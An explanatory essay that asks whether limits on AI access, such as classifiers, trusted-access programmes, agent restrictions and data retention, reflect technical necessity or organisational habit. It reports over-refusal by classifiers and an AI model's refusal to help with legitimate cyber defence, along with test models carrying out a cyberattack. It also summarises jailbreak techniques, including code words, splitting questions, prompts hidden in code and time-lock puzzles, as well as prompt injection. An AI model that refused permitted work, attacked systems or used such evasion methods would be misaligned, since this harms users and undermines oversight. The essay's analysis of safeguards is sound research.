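# Whether limits on access to AI systems come from technical necessity or from organisational habit

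## What AI access restrictions are and the explanations given for them

An AI access restriction is any limit on who may use an AI system, what it will answer, what it may do, or what record its operator keeps of the use. AI companies impose most of these limits, and their customers and governments impose the rest. Restrictions are practical because companies mostly keep the strongest models on their own servers and sell access through an app or a programming interface. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a company hosting a model can monitor its use, slow it down, cut off a user or update the safeguards. If the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) for anyone to download, it loses those powers over the downloaded copies.

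Companies often give technical reasons for restricting access to an AI system, such as safeguards that are not yet good enough or a shortage of computing power. Sometimes these reasons fully explain the restriction. But a restriction can also remain after the original reason for it is gone, because the organisation has built jobs, routines and fears around it. Better safeguards will eventually end a restriction that exists because safeguards are inadequate, but not one that persists out of habit.

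### Four kinds of restriction

Some restrictions determine who can use a model. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* that when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was preparing to release its model Astra in September 2026, it reserved the full cybersecurity abilities for a small group of testers, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. Programmes that give vetted users a version of a model with fewer limits are called trusted access.

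Other restrictions determine what a model will answer. Anthropic redirects certain requests from its Claude Fable models to a weaker model. According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, these requests involve offensive hacking techniques, a large share of dual-purpose biology such as virology and drug design, and a narrow set of tasks in building large AI models.

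Another kind of restriction applies to AI agents, which take actions such as clicking through websites as well as producing text. Anthropic's browser agent, Claude in Chrome, is not allowed to make purchases or create accounts, even with the user's permission, according to the company's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*.

Restrictions can also cover storage and monitoring. Some business customers have "zero data retention" arrangements, under which the developer does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days' retention for its most capable models, even for these customers, though it later made exceptions. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets out the rule.

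In practice, these kinds of restriction depend on one another. Anthropic keeps the data partly to catch people who are evading its limits on answers. A developer that knows who its users are can let the model answer more of their questions, which is the purpose of trusted access.

### The vocabulary of safeguards

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop misuse or accidents, such as training a model to refuse, filtering its traffic, monitoring it, or vetting the people who use it. Much of the filtering is done by classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that read requests or answers and flag those that appear harmful. On the Fable models, a flag usually triggers a fallback, which sends the request to a less capable model that may still answer it.

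A classifier can produce a false positive, which blocks a harmless request, or a false negative, which lets a harmful one through. With a given classifier, a developer can usually reduce one only by accepting more of the other. Anthropic chose to accept more false positives by setting its cybersecurity classifiers to block a band of requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this band the safety margin.

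False positives can do damage. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test planned and carried out a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. Forlini reports that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models in its defence, but they refused. It used an open Chinese model instead.

Much knowledge is dual use, or useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A pharmacologist and a poisoner could use the same words to ask how to do that.

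People also try to get past safeguards on purpose, and a way of prompting a model that does this is called a jailbreak. Anthropic describes one method in which people resubmit a prompt hundreds of times with small changes, hoping that some version works. Some jailbreaks unlock a single borderline behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful ones. How much a jailbreak matters depends on marginal risk, the harm a system makes possible beyond what people can already do with other tools. A jailbreak adds very little risk if it extracts only what a weaker public model would have provided anyway.

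### Three grades of technical constraint

A technical constraint is a limit on what present tools can detect, verify or supply, and it would remain if everyone involved wanted the restriction gone. Constraints come in three grades:

- *Impossible in principle*: no tool could do the job, now or later.
- *Impossible with present tools*: nobody knows how to do it yet.
- *Possible but expensive*: somebody could do it, at a cost in money, staff, computing power or delay.

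Impossibility in principle is hard to prove, but some proofs exist. Ball (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, shows that for some language models, an attacker can easily construct harmful prompts that no efficient filter can tell from harmless ones. This is a strong result, but it applies only to filters outside the model, and it proves that such models exist, not that every filter fails on every model. It also does not require any particular restriction. A developer who cannot separate harmful prompts from harmless ones can block both, let some harmful prompts through, or try to build the judgment into the model itself, as Ball's conclusion suggests.

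Anthropic makes a similar but looser claim, that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, yet it released Fable 5. The impossibility of a perfect safeguard therefore cannot, on its own, be the reason for withholding a model. The argument has to be about how much failure is tolerable, and people who agree on all the computer science can still disagree about that.

Some restrictions depend on the limits of current tools. On the day it dropped the waiting list for GPT-3, OpenAI (2021) prohibited adult content on the grounds that its system was "not currently able to reliably discern harmful from acceptable use". It added that it intended to allow acceptable use within some categories as the system improved. A reason like this should stop applying once the tools are good enough, even if nobody can say in advance when that will be.

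The 30-day retention rule shows that a restriction described as necessary may be avoidable, though at greater expense. Anthropic correctly notes that some attacks become visible only across many requests, so a system that checks each request alone and then discards it will miss them. In August 2026 the company called its retention plan "essential" for catching such attacks. That same month, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI was testing a system that looks for patterns across related interactions while the data stay on the customer's infrastructure, or with OpenAI under encryption keys that the customer controls. OpenAI's staff would see only a narrow safety signal.

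Anthropic then announced something similar. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a design in which customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts, automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic, and any flags go to the customer's staff. Somebody still has to keep the data for a while, as originally claimed, but it doesn't have to be Anthropic. The obstacle had been design work, which Anthropic did with more than 100 customers. It also promised eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the new system was ready, so it presumably judged weaker detection for them acceptable in the meantime.

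People call restrictions "technically necessary" in such cases mostly because the phrase leaves out its conditions. The full phrase would be "necessary to reach this goal, by this date, with this budget". Engineers who use the short version are being honest, because they take the date and budget as fixed, but outsiders hear a claim about what computers can do.

A short deadline alone can make an expensive task impossible. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. With a few months and a budget for examining passports, it could probably have checked users' nationality. The near-total block on biology questions at Fable 5's launch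 also came from time pressure, since waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

Access limits that are explained in technical terms can also come from a shortage of staff. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) considers why AI companies hesitate to give outside testers deeper access to their models. The first worry is leaks of trade secrets and security information. Technical, legal and physical protections could reduce that risk, but a company may have nobody with the experience or the time to set them up.

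Expense can still be a good reason, since some costs are too high for any sensible organisation to pay. Other costs are bearable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company now monitors all of Astra's external tool use for misbehaviour, "with significant compute cost". But when an organisation gives cost as its reason, people can ask how much and who should pay, questions that a claim of impossibility shuts off.

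### Self-reinforcement and plain caution

The rival explanation is institutional self-reinforcement, in which a restriction creates the routines, interests and fears that keep it in place. The idea comes from the study of path dependence in economics and politics. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) describes processes in which each step in one direction makes another step in that direction more likely, because switching to an alternative keeps getting harder.

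Pierson illustrates this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats the process. The chance of drawing red is 1/2 at first, 2/3 after one red, and 3/4 after two reds in a row. The early draws are luck and don't show that red is better than black, but they strongly influence the mix at which the urn eventually settles.

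*Organizational Path Dependence* (Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch, 2009) applies the idea of path dependence to organisations and divides the process into three phases. At first the organisation has a wide choice. Then a decision sets off a self-reinforcing pattern that narrows its options. In the final phase, lock-in, the organisation keeps reproducing the pattern even though better alternatives are available. The paper argues that this is more than routine or inertia, and lists fear of uncertainty, selective perception and the wish to hold on to power among its possible drivers.

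Suppose a company bars its agent from banking websites after one bad test. It then writes the ban into its training material, hires a team to handle exceptions and assures its insurer that the ban exists. Each step is sensible, but each makes the ban harder to lift, even though the agent has not become any more dangerous.

Caution can look exactly like habit from outside, but a cautious organisation would change its rule if the evidence changed. It may reasonably ask for more evidence before loosening a rule than before tightening it, because failing to block one request for help with a biological weapon could do far more harm than blocking a great many homework questions.

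An organisation can set a lifting condition in advance, meaning a stated, checkable result that would end or narrow a restriction. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of whether to publish model weights, recommends that a release memorandum state the evidence behind its estimates and "define what would reopen the decision". OpenAI promised to widen access to Astra's cyber abilities once it was confident of "the right calibration", but this falls short of a lifting condition because nobody outside the company could tell whether the calibration was right.

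### Law, liability, money and reputation

Technical need and habit are not the only causes of access restrictions. The most obvious other cause is law, as with the order of 12 June, but governments can also get restrictions by asking for them. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that later that month OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the Trump administration, at the administration's request, and said that such a process should not become the long-term default.

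Liability is another explanation. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists managing potential liabilities among the reasonable arguments for giving different users different levels of access.

Commercial interest is harder to identify as a motive because it often favours the same restrictions as safety. OpenAI regards sales of AI for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue, so a vetted group of security customers is also a sales channel, though that does not show that revenue motivated the vetting. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract its models' reasoning, which also protects it from competitors who want to train on that reasoning. The role of reputation is even less clear. RUSI notes that some people saw the restricted release of Anthropic's Mythos as a publicity stunt, and that sincere alarm and the wish to impress investors have long coexisted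 inside AI companies.

A single product can have limits with several of these causes. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* treats prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page hijack the agent, as the biggest risk. It also says that the agent cannot open known pirate sites, may not gather images of faces, and is off by default in organisations that have enabled settings for the US health-privacy law HIPAA. The reason for blocking pirate sites would remain even if prompt injection were solved.

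The reason for a restriction can also change while the restriction looks the same. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and chose to limit it to a small number of trusted partners. Three days later, the government's order ended their access too. On 26 June, the government approved restoring access for a set of US organisations. Ordinary customers had no access throughout those weeks, but the reason changed from the company's judgment to a government order, and then to some combination of the two.

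### The question to ask of a restriction

If a restriction would be lifted once the technical obstacle disappeared, the technical reason explains it. Sometimes only part of the restriction would be lifted. For example, a way to detect misuse without Anthropic holding the data removed one part of the retention rule, but the data still had to be stored.

If a restriction would remain after the technical problem was solved, something else is keeping it in place, but that may not be habit. In mid-June 2026, a flawless classifier might have persuaded the government to withdraw its order, but Anthropic could not legally have restored foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 while the order stood. Law, contracts, revenue and fear of bad publicity all have to be ruled out before a restriction can be attributed to habit.

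## When imperfect safeguards make a broad restriction necessary

An imperfect classifier that blocks a thousand harmless requests for every harmful one may be set correctly, or the organisation running it may have stopped paying attention. Which is true depends on how rare harmful requests are, how well the classifier recognises them, and how much worse it is to let a harmful request through than to turn away an honest user.

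### How a threshold decides

The classifier estimates the probability, p, that each request is harmful. The system blocks every request whose p exceeds a threshold the developer set in advance.

Let cFP be the cost of a false positive, or wrong block, and cFN the cost of a false negative, or miss. Blocking is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × cFP. Answering is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × cFN. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

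p × cFN > (1 − p) × cFP,

which rearranges to the rule: block when

p > cFP / (cFP + cFN).

If blocking a harmless request does as much harm as allowing a harmful one, the system should block requests that are more than 50% likely to be harmful. If allowing a harmful request does 99 times as much harm, the threshold falls to 1%, and the system should block even a request that is 98% likely to be harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives an example from banking, where it can be rational to refuse a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

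The rule works only if the classifier that produces p is calibrated, so that about 1% of the requests it scores at 1% are harmful, as the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) explains. Calibration is hard to check when harmful requests are very rare. Developers can also find a threshold by trial instead of using the formula. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes adding up the cost of errors on test data at each possible threshold and choosing the one with the lowest total.

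The harm done by a safeguard's mistakes depends partly on how the developer builds the product. If blocked requests go to a weaker model instead of being refused, a wrong block is less annoying. That lowers the harm from blocking a legitimate request (cFP), which justifies blocking more. If the model adds little risk beyond what already exists without it, the harm from missing a dangerous request (cFN) is lower, which calls for a higher threshold for blocking.

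### A worked example

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier flags 95% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. If the service blocks every flagged request, it blocks 95 harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones each day.

Engineers who build alarms for computer break-ins have known about this problem for decades. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate is what limits the performance of such a system. When attacks are rare, even a small error rate on innocent traffic produces far more false alarms than real ones.

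The filter in the example prevents 95 misses but causes about 100,000 wrong blocks, so it is worth using if one miss does more harm than about 1,050 wrong blocks. Most people would probably accept that ratio to stop serious help with a nerve agent, but not to stop a rude poem.

We can also use the same numbers to work out when a filter isn't enough and the developer should block the whole subject. The table gives the daily harm from three policies, using one wrong block as the unit.

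| Cost of one miss | Answer everything | Use the filter | Block everything |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 wrong blocks | 50,000 | 102,500 | 10 million |
| 100,000 wrong blocks | 10 million | 600,000 | 10 million |
| 5 million wrong blocks | 500 million | 25 million | 10 million |

Blocking every request becomes the least harmful policy once a single miss does more damage than about 2 million wrong blocks. The five harmful requests that get through each day then do more damage than turning everybody away. A developer who says that its safeguards are not yet good enough for release is, in these terms, judging that the damage from a miss is above this threshold. A classifier that caught 99 of the 100 harmful requests, with the same rate of false positives, would raise the threshold to nearly 10 million wrong blocks.

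A good classifier will wrongly block 100,000 requests a day when harmful requests are rare and missing one has serious consequences, so wrong blocks on that scale do not prove that a restriction persists out of habit.

The weak point of the argument is the cost ratio, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, acknowledges that nobody can quantify the risk of catastrophic misuse from solid real-world statistics. A developer who assumes that misuse would do enough harm can therefore justify any restriction.

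People can disagree by a factor of a thousand about how bad a miss is in the example and still agree that the filter is worth having. They will find it harder to agree on how broad to make it. Suppose the developer lowers the threshold, so that the classifier catches 97 harmful requests instead of 95 but flags 2% of harmless traffic instead of 1%. Catching those two extra requests means another 100,000 wrong blocks, or 50,000 for each. Someone who thinks a miss is as bad as 10,000 wrong blocks should want the original filter but oppose this extension. A safety margin like the one on Fable 5 therefore needs its own justification, even if the case for some filter is overwhelming.

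*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tests ways of detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. To set their thresholds, the Google DeepMind researchers chose a weight of 50 for the rate of wrong blocks on ordinary requests, 5 for the rate of misses, and 2 for the rate of wrong blocks on harmless security questions that resemble attacks.

The weights of 50 for wrong blocks and 5 for misses apply to rates, and harmless requests are far more common than harmful ones. In the traffic of the worked example, one percentage point is 100,000 harmless requests or a single harmful one, so a miss would count as much as about 10,000 wrong blocks. An outsider who thinks that figure is too high or too low can argue with it.

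When Kramár and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the classifier, it wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding requests and 14% of the harmless security questions. Because security questions have a low weight in an average over all traffic, that average would suggest the filter causes almost no disruption, even though it would often disrupt a security analyst's work.

### Moving the threshold or improving the classifier

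Suppose a chemist finds that a chatbot now answers questions it used to refuse. The chemist can't tell whether the developer raised the threshold for refusal or installed a better classifier. Raising the threshold also lets more harmful requests through, while a better classifier distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones more reliably and can reduce both mistaken refusals and harmful answers.

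Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, use breast cancer screening to illustrate the difference between changing a test's threshold and improving the test. If doctors follow up every case in which the probability of cancer is above 5%, they might find 80 of 100 cancers and wrongly alarm 20 of 100 healthy women. If they lower the threshold to 2%, they might find 95 cancers but alarm 50 healthy women, even though the test is no better. Plotting the two rates at every possible threshold gives the ROC curve. Changing the threshold moves the result to another point on the same curve, whereas a better test produces a higher curve.

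To show that a classifier has improved, a developer has to publish its rates of wrongful refusals and missed attacks before and after the change, using the same test requests and the same definition of harm. Announcing that wrongful refusals have halved is not enough, because the classifier may also be missing more attacks. If both rates fell, the classifier is better. If one fell and the other rose, the developer may have only moved the threshold, or may have improved the classifier as well. It can show which happened by publishing both error rates across all thresholds, or by holding the rate of wrongful refusals fixed and reporting how many attacks each version catches.

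If a developer loosens a limit without improving its classifier, the obstacles to detection remain. The developer has changed its view of the trade-offs, or learned something about them, and it is fair to ask whether it could have done so earlier.

### How far classifiers improved in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented case is Anthropic's series of Constitutional Classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a "constitution", a written list of permitted content, such as explanations of school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as how to obtain restricted chemicals. They used a language model to generate a large set of training examples from the list, then translated the examples, rephrased them and wrapped them in known jailbreaks to add variety. They trained one classifier to check the user's prompt and another to check the answer as the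 model wrote it, so that the system could stop an answer halfway.

Anthropic tuned its first prototype safeguard to put resistance to attack ahead of almost everything else. It invited 405 people to break the prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody had submitted one that got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service.

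The team then lengthened the list of harmless topics, varied the training examples further and reset the thresholds. On the same weapons topics, the refusal rate fell to about 1.74%, and fewer of a sample of the earlier attacks succeeded. The attack comparison favours the new version, because the attackers had designed those attacks against the old one. Even so, most of the earlier 44% refusal rate evidently came from an early design rather than any permanent difficulty in telling weapons questions from chemistry homework.

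A version that covered only chemical weapons blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14% for the model's own training. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. Sharma and colleagues chose its thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible while keeping false positives below fixed limits, such as an increase of half a percentage point on one set of ordinary conversations. Setting such a limit also involves weighing false positives against missed attacks, even though it doesn't assign a value to the harm from a missed attack.

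Attackers later found two weaknesses. They could scatter a forbidden question through a block of computer code and have the model reassemble it, or they could have the model answer in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents. A classifier that sees only the answer may not recognise what the code words refer to.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded with a classifier that reads each answer together with the question. It was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run than the old pair. To save money, they put a cheaper classifier in front of it, which reads everything and passes on only what looks suspicious. A false alarm at this first stage uses a little more computing but doesn't cause a refusal, so the developer can set a low threshold there.

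The first stage of the final system is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, which are numbers the model already computes while producing text. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier.

| System | Computing cost of safeguards (old system = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 test queries | Traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old pair of classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
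| Question and answer read together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheaper classifier in front | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Serious jailbreaks and refusals both became rarer between the old system and the final one, and the computing power required fell by more than 95%. A change of threshold alone can't explain this, so the classifier itself improved. The last step is harder to interpret because jailbreaks fell while refusals rose, and a change of threshold may have contributed. The exact jailbreak rates are also uncertain, since testers found only 13 serious jailbreaks in the old system and one in the final one.

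The table's figures show that wrongful refusals fell by about a third. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports a drop of 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the 0.38% came from the chemical-weapons version, on a small sample of conversations with an older model, while the 0.05% came from a month of traffic on a system covering all CBRN weapons. The reduction in computing overhead, to around 1%, is less doubtful, and it matters most to a company short of computing power.

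These researchers concentrate on universal jailbreaks because failing to block a single harmful answer is rarely catastrophic. Anthropic expects that someone without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to build a weapon. Sharma and colleagues modelled such a project as a chain of steps. Based on their most successful attacker, they assumed a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting ten detailed answers in a row is about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak removes that protection because the same trick works at every step. Nobody found one against the final system in about 1,700 hours of testing, although experts outside the bounty programme had used considerable effort and automated tools to break the previous version.

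Cybersecurity is harder because requests to attack a system look much like requests to defend one. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, the simplest probe missed 99% of attacks buried in very long prompts. A redesigned probe missed only 3% of these, but it still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as part of a story, compared with 21% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Using a probe first, and Flash only when the probe's result was inconclusive, gave a lower overall error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. A company that blocks cybersecurity questions broadly can therefore still cite a real limit of present tools.

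Filters miss things partly because they have to decide while the user waits. Anthropic notes that classifiers that review conversations afterwards can perform better because they have more time and computing power. A developer willing to accept slower answers and use more computing power could therefore avoid some misses.

### What no filter can promise

The mathematical limits on filters arise largely because a filter normally uses less computing than the model it protects. Ball uses a cryptographic device called a time-lock puzzle, which hides a message until somebody has done a set amount of computing. The model can do enough computing to recover a harmful instruction hidden this way, but a much faster filter can't, so it processes the message as an ordinary prompt.

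Filtering the answers can also fail. Ball describes cases in which even a filter that runs for longer than the model can't recognise a harmful answer, because judging the harm is too hard. These proofs rest on standard cryptographic assumptions and cover only filters outside the model, so they don't apply directly to probes, which read its internal workings.

Dual use creates a more ordinary limit. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. The answer would help both a vaccine researcher and somebody who wants a virus to escape the immune system. Even an excellent classifier has to give both people the same score if it reads only the question. The vaccine researcher can explain why they are asking, but the other person can type the same explanation.

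Attackers can break a plainly harmful question into a series of innocent-looking ones. A developer that can see only the text must then either refuse the whole series to everyone or answer it for everyone. In such cases a broad restriction may be necessary, and a better text classifier will not remove the need for it.

### What a user's identity adds

Anthropic says that legitimate break-in testing of computer systems differs from a crime in who does the work and with what authorisation. It expected to block requests for such testing on Fable 5 until it could better limit access to people it knew to be acting legitimately. Verified identity is evidence that the text of a request doesn't contain, and it affects the threshold rule through p.

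Elkan proved how to adjust a probability when a case comes from a population with a different share of harmful cases. The adjustment multiplies the odds by a constant. Suppose the classifier gives a request a 1 in 1,000 probability of being harmful in the general traffic of the worked example, and vetted customers send harmful requests a hundred times less often than the public. The same request from a vetted customer then has a probability of about 1 in 100,000 of being harmful. If missing a harmful request is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the system should refuse requests whose probability of harm is above about 1 in 10,000. It should therefore refuse this request from a member of the public and answer it from a vetted customer.

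The calculation assumes that harmless requests look alike in both groups, which is doubtful. Professional security testers send many alarming but harmless requests, so an alarming request from one of them is even less suspicious than the formula implies. But criminals have good reason to steal a vetted account. Anthropic, which exempts some manually vetted users from its real-time classifiers, pays outside firms to look for leaked access keys, especially those of exempt organisations.

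Vetting some users can also justify a stricter rule for everyone else. Once most virologists have moved to a vetted service, a virology question from an anonymous account becomes more likely to come from someone with bad intentions.

Wybitul proposes requiring proof of identity for moderately sensitive biology and a biosafety certificate for the most sensitive. Existing services can check an identity for less than $2 per user. He estimates that requiring verification for every question related to pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. If a system offered verification only where it would otherwise refuse, honest users would lose nothing, since they could still accept the refusal. The scheme is untested. It would tie real names to sensitive questions, which creates a risk of surveillance, and researchers in some countries may be unable to get the certificate.

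Companies already run simpler versions. Through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI gives selected institutions more detailed answers on dual-use biology after reviewing their biosafety, security and intended work. It still blocks help with weapons, and it acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers. If an institution could pass such a check, the fact that a classifier can't detect intent no longer explains a refusal. If the developer still turns the institution away, the reason must be the cost of vetting, the risk of a stolen account, or something unrelated to detection.

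## How organisations keep a restriction after its reason has weakened

A restriction usually costs less to keep than to set up. A company that has already trained a classifier and hired reviewers pays little to run them for another month, while anyone who wants to stop has to do new work to show that stopping is safe. Researchers in political science, economics and workplace safety have described several ways a rule can outlast its reason. Very little of their evidence comes from AI companies, so we can use it to decide what to look for in an AI restriction, but not to show that any particular one persists out of habit.

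### Four sources of increasing returns

Four mechanisms could keep an organisation on its current course: set-up costs, learning, coordination and adaptive expectations. Pierson takes them from the economist Brian Arthur, who used them to explain how one technology can drive out another. They produce what economists call increasing returns, which means that the longer people follow a course, the more attractive it becomes compared with the alternatives.

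*Set-up costs* encourage people to stick with what they have paid for. To vet biologists, an AI company has to write criteria, build an application form, hire reviewers and connect their decisions to the model's filters. After that, it can cheaply vet another thousand applicants or restrict another subject, so set-up costs may make restrictions spread as well as last. Technical progress can have a similar effect. When Anthropic made its classifiers far cheaper to run, it weakened one argument for switching them off.

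*Learning* helps keep an existing rule in place because people get better at what they practise. Reviewers learn to spot suspicious applications, and customers learn to word requests so that they pass the filter. Nobody gets the same practice at running the service without the restriction. The company also learns less from blocked requests than from answered ones, because it never sees what the user would have done with the answer.

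*Coordination* matters when a practice becomes more useful as others adopt it. A bank might approve a chatbot for its staff because the developer blocks certain uses, and then mention those blocks in its compliance documents. If a rival developer adopts a matching rule, customers can no longer avoid the restriction by switching to that rival, so the first developer loses less business by keeping it. To lift the rule, the first developer would have to renegotiate contracts and explain why it no longer had the same restriction as its rival.

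*Adaptive expectations* arise when people act on what they expect others to do, and so help make it happen. If virologists expect a chatbot to refuse their questions, they stop asking. The company then sees little demand for the blocked answers, and a manager may conclude that the restriction does hardly any harm.

Pierson argues that increasing returns are harder to escape in politics than in markets. Customers can leave a firm that chooses badly, but people living under a bad law can seldom switch to a better one. An AI company's own restrictions should therefore be easier to change than a government's. A company that loses enough customers to a rival, as Anthropic lost Hugging Face during the cyberattack, has a reason to re-examine its filters. This pressure is weaker if all the strong models have the same restrictions.

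Some rules are hard to change because their designers wanted them to be. Pierson gives the example of a monarch who lets parliament control taxation so that people can trust him not to seize their wealth. A company's safety promise likewise reassures people only if the company can't drop it the first time it loses a sale. A restriction can therefore be hard to lift without anything having gone wrong.

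### When path dependence is the wrong explanation

Pierson complains that scholars often use "path dependence" to mean only that history matters, which is true of almost everything. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis raise a more damaging objection in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. They accept that early choices have lasting effects but deny that this usually amounts to a mistake. Keeping data for 30 days when 28 would have worked equally well does no harm. A choice that was sensible given what people knew at the time may look bad later, but nobody could have avoided it. They reserve "third-degree path dependence" for cases in which people knew of a better option and could have taken it but didn't. They warn that the many examples of the harmless kinds make this rarer kind seem more plausible than it is.

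An organisation may also keep a restriction because replacing it would cost more than it saves. Suppose a better filter would save a company $1 million a year in lost business but cost $3 million to build and test. If the company plans to retire the model in two years, it should keep the crude filter, even if users complain.

Pierson replies that an unavoidable error is still worth explaining, and that markets do little to correct institutions. This is a good defence for a historian, but anyone criticising a restriction has to meet the economists' standard by showing that a better rule was available and would have justified the effort and expense of changing.

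Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2020), in *On the Theory of Organizational Path Dependence*, object to loose uses of the word "path" and apply it only to a rigid pattern that grew out of positive feedback and the unintended consequences of earlier decisions. A rule that survives because nobody has reviewed it doesn't qualify. Such a rule may disappear as soon as somebody reviews it, while a self-reinforcing one can survive the review because people have come to depend on it.

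Even with a narrow definition, path dependence is hard to demonstrate. *The missing link between the theory and empirics of path dependence* argues that it is still unclear how scholars can support claims about it with evidence, and concludes that path dependence is "not yet a theory". Garud, Kumaraswamy and Karnøe (2017) think the usual account portrays people as too passive. In their view, people deliberately manipulate the mechanisms that reinforce a path, and lock-in is only a temporary pause. For example, an AI company that wants a restriction to last could encourage customers to write it into their contracts.

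*The Development of Political Institutions* (Ferrara, 2022) describes two processes that sustain institutions. In the first, an institution gives a group more power, which the group uses to expand the institution. In the second, people come to see the institution as the standard of proper conduct, so keeping it seems right. A safety team that approves product launches might gain influence in the first way, while the second might make a developer look irresponsible for answering virology questions that its rivals refuse. But Ferrara also describes institutional decay, in which so many people defect from the rules that the rules no longer govern behaviour. Users of a restricted model can defect by borrowing accounts or moving to a rival, and staff can do so by approving every exception.

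Excessive rules may encourage this. In *Facing Inflated Rules*, Grund and Monschau (2025) had 220 people play a game in groups of four. Each player received ten tokens a round, and everyone earned a bonus if their group contributed at least 20 tokens in total, or 22 in some groups. After ten rounds, most groups received a rule telling each member how much to give. Some of these rules added up to exactly the required amount, while others added up to two tokens more. Players obeyed the inflated rules less often, and their groups were less likely to contribute exactly the target amount, but they met or exceeded it about as often as groups with exact rules.

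Nearly all the players were students, and nobody punished them for breaking the rule. The result is therefore more relevant to a workplace ban on chatbots, which staff can quietly ignore, than to a filter that blocks requests whether or not users agree with it.

### Safety clutter

Workplace safety researchers have studied rules that outlive their usefulness. In *What is safety clutter, really?*, Lingard credits Drew Rae and colleagues with coining the term "safety clutter" in 2018. The term covers procedures, documents, roles and activities that people carry out in the name of safety but that do not make the work itself safer.

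As Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, in *Safety clutter*, recount, Rae and his colleagues identified three ways in which clutter grows:

- *Duplication*: several activities do the same job. An AI company might pay two teams to review the same flagged conversations.
- *Generalisation*: a rule spreads beyond the setting that justified it, as when office staff have to follow rules meant for dangerous fieldwork. A limit on election questions could grow into a limit on politics in general, and Google's limits on political questions to its Gemini chatbot are one place to look for this.
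- *Over-specification*: a simple precaution becomes a detailed procedure. A short check of a customer's identity might turn into a long form about every intended use.

Duplication is the hardest of these to judge in AI. Two filters that look redundant may miss different attacks, so the second is unnecessary only if it catches nothing that the first one misses.

Rae and his colleagues also found that safety tasks are easier to add than to remove, and that accidents or outside pressure often prompt additions, while little prompts anyone to review existing tasks. Review dates and lifting conditions are attempts to prompt such reviews. The safety-software vendor myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it* quotes their finding that in all the organisations they studied, "evidence is not demanded for adding activities". They also warned that attempts to simplify safety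 rules tend to make them more general. An AI company that replaced five narrow limits with one broad ban would have fewer rules but would restrict access more.

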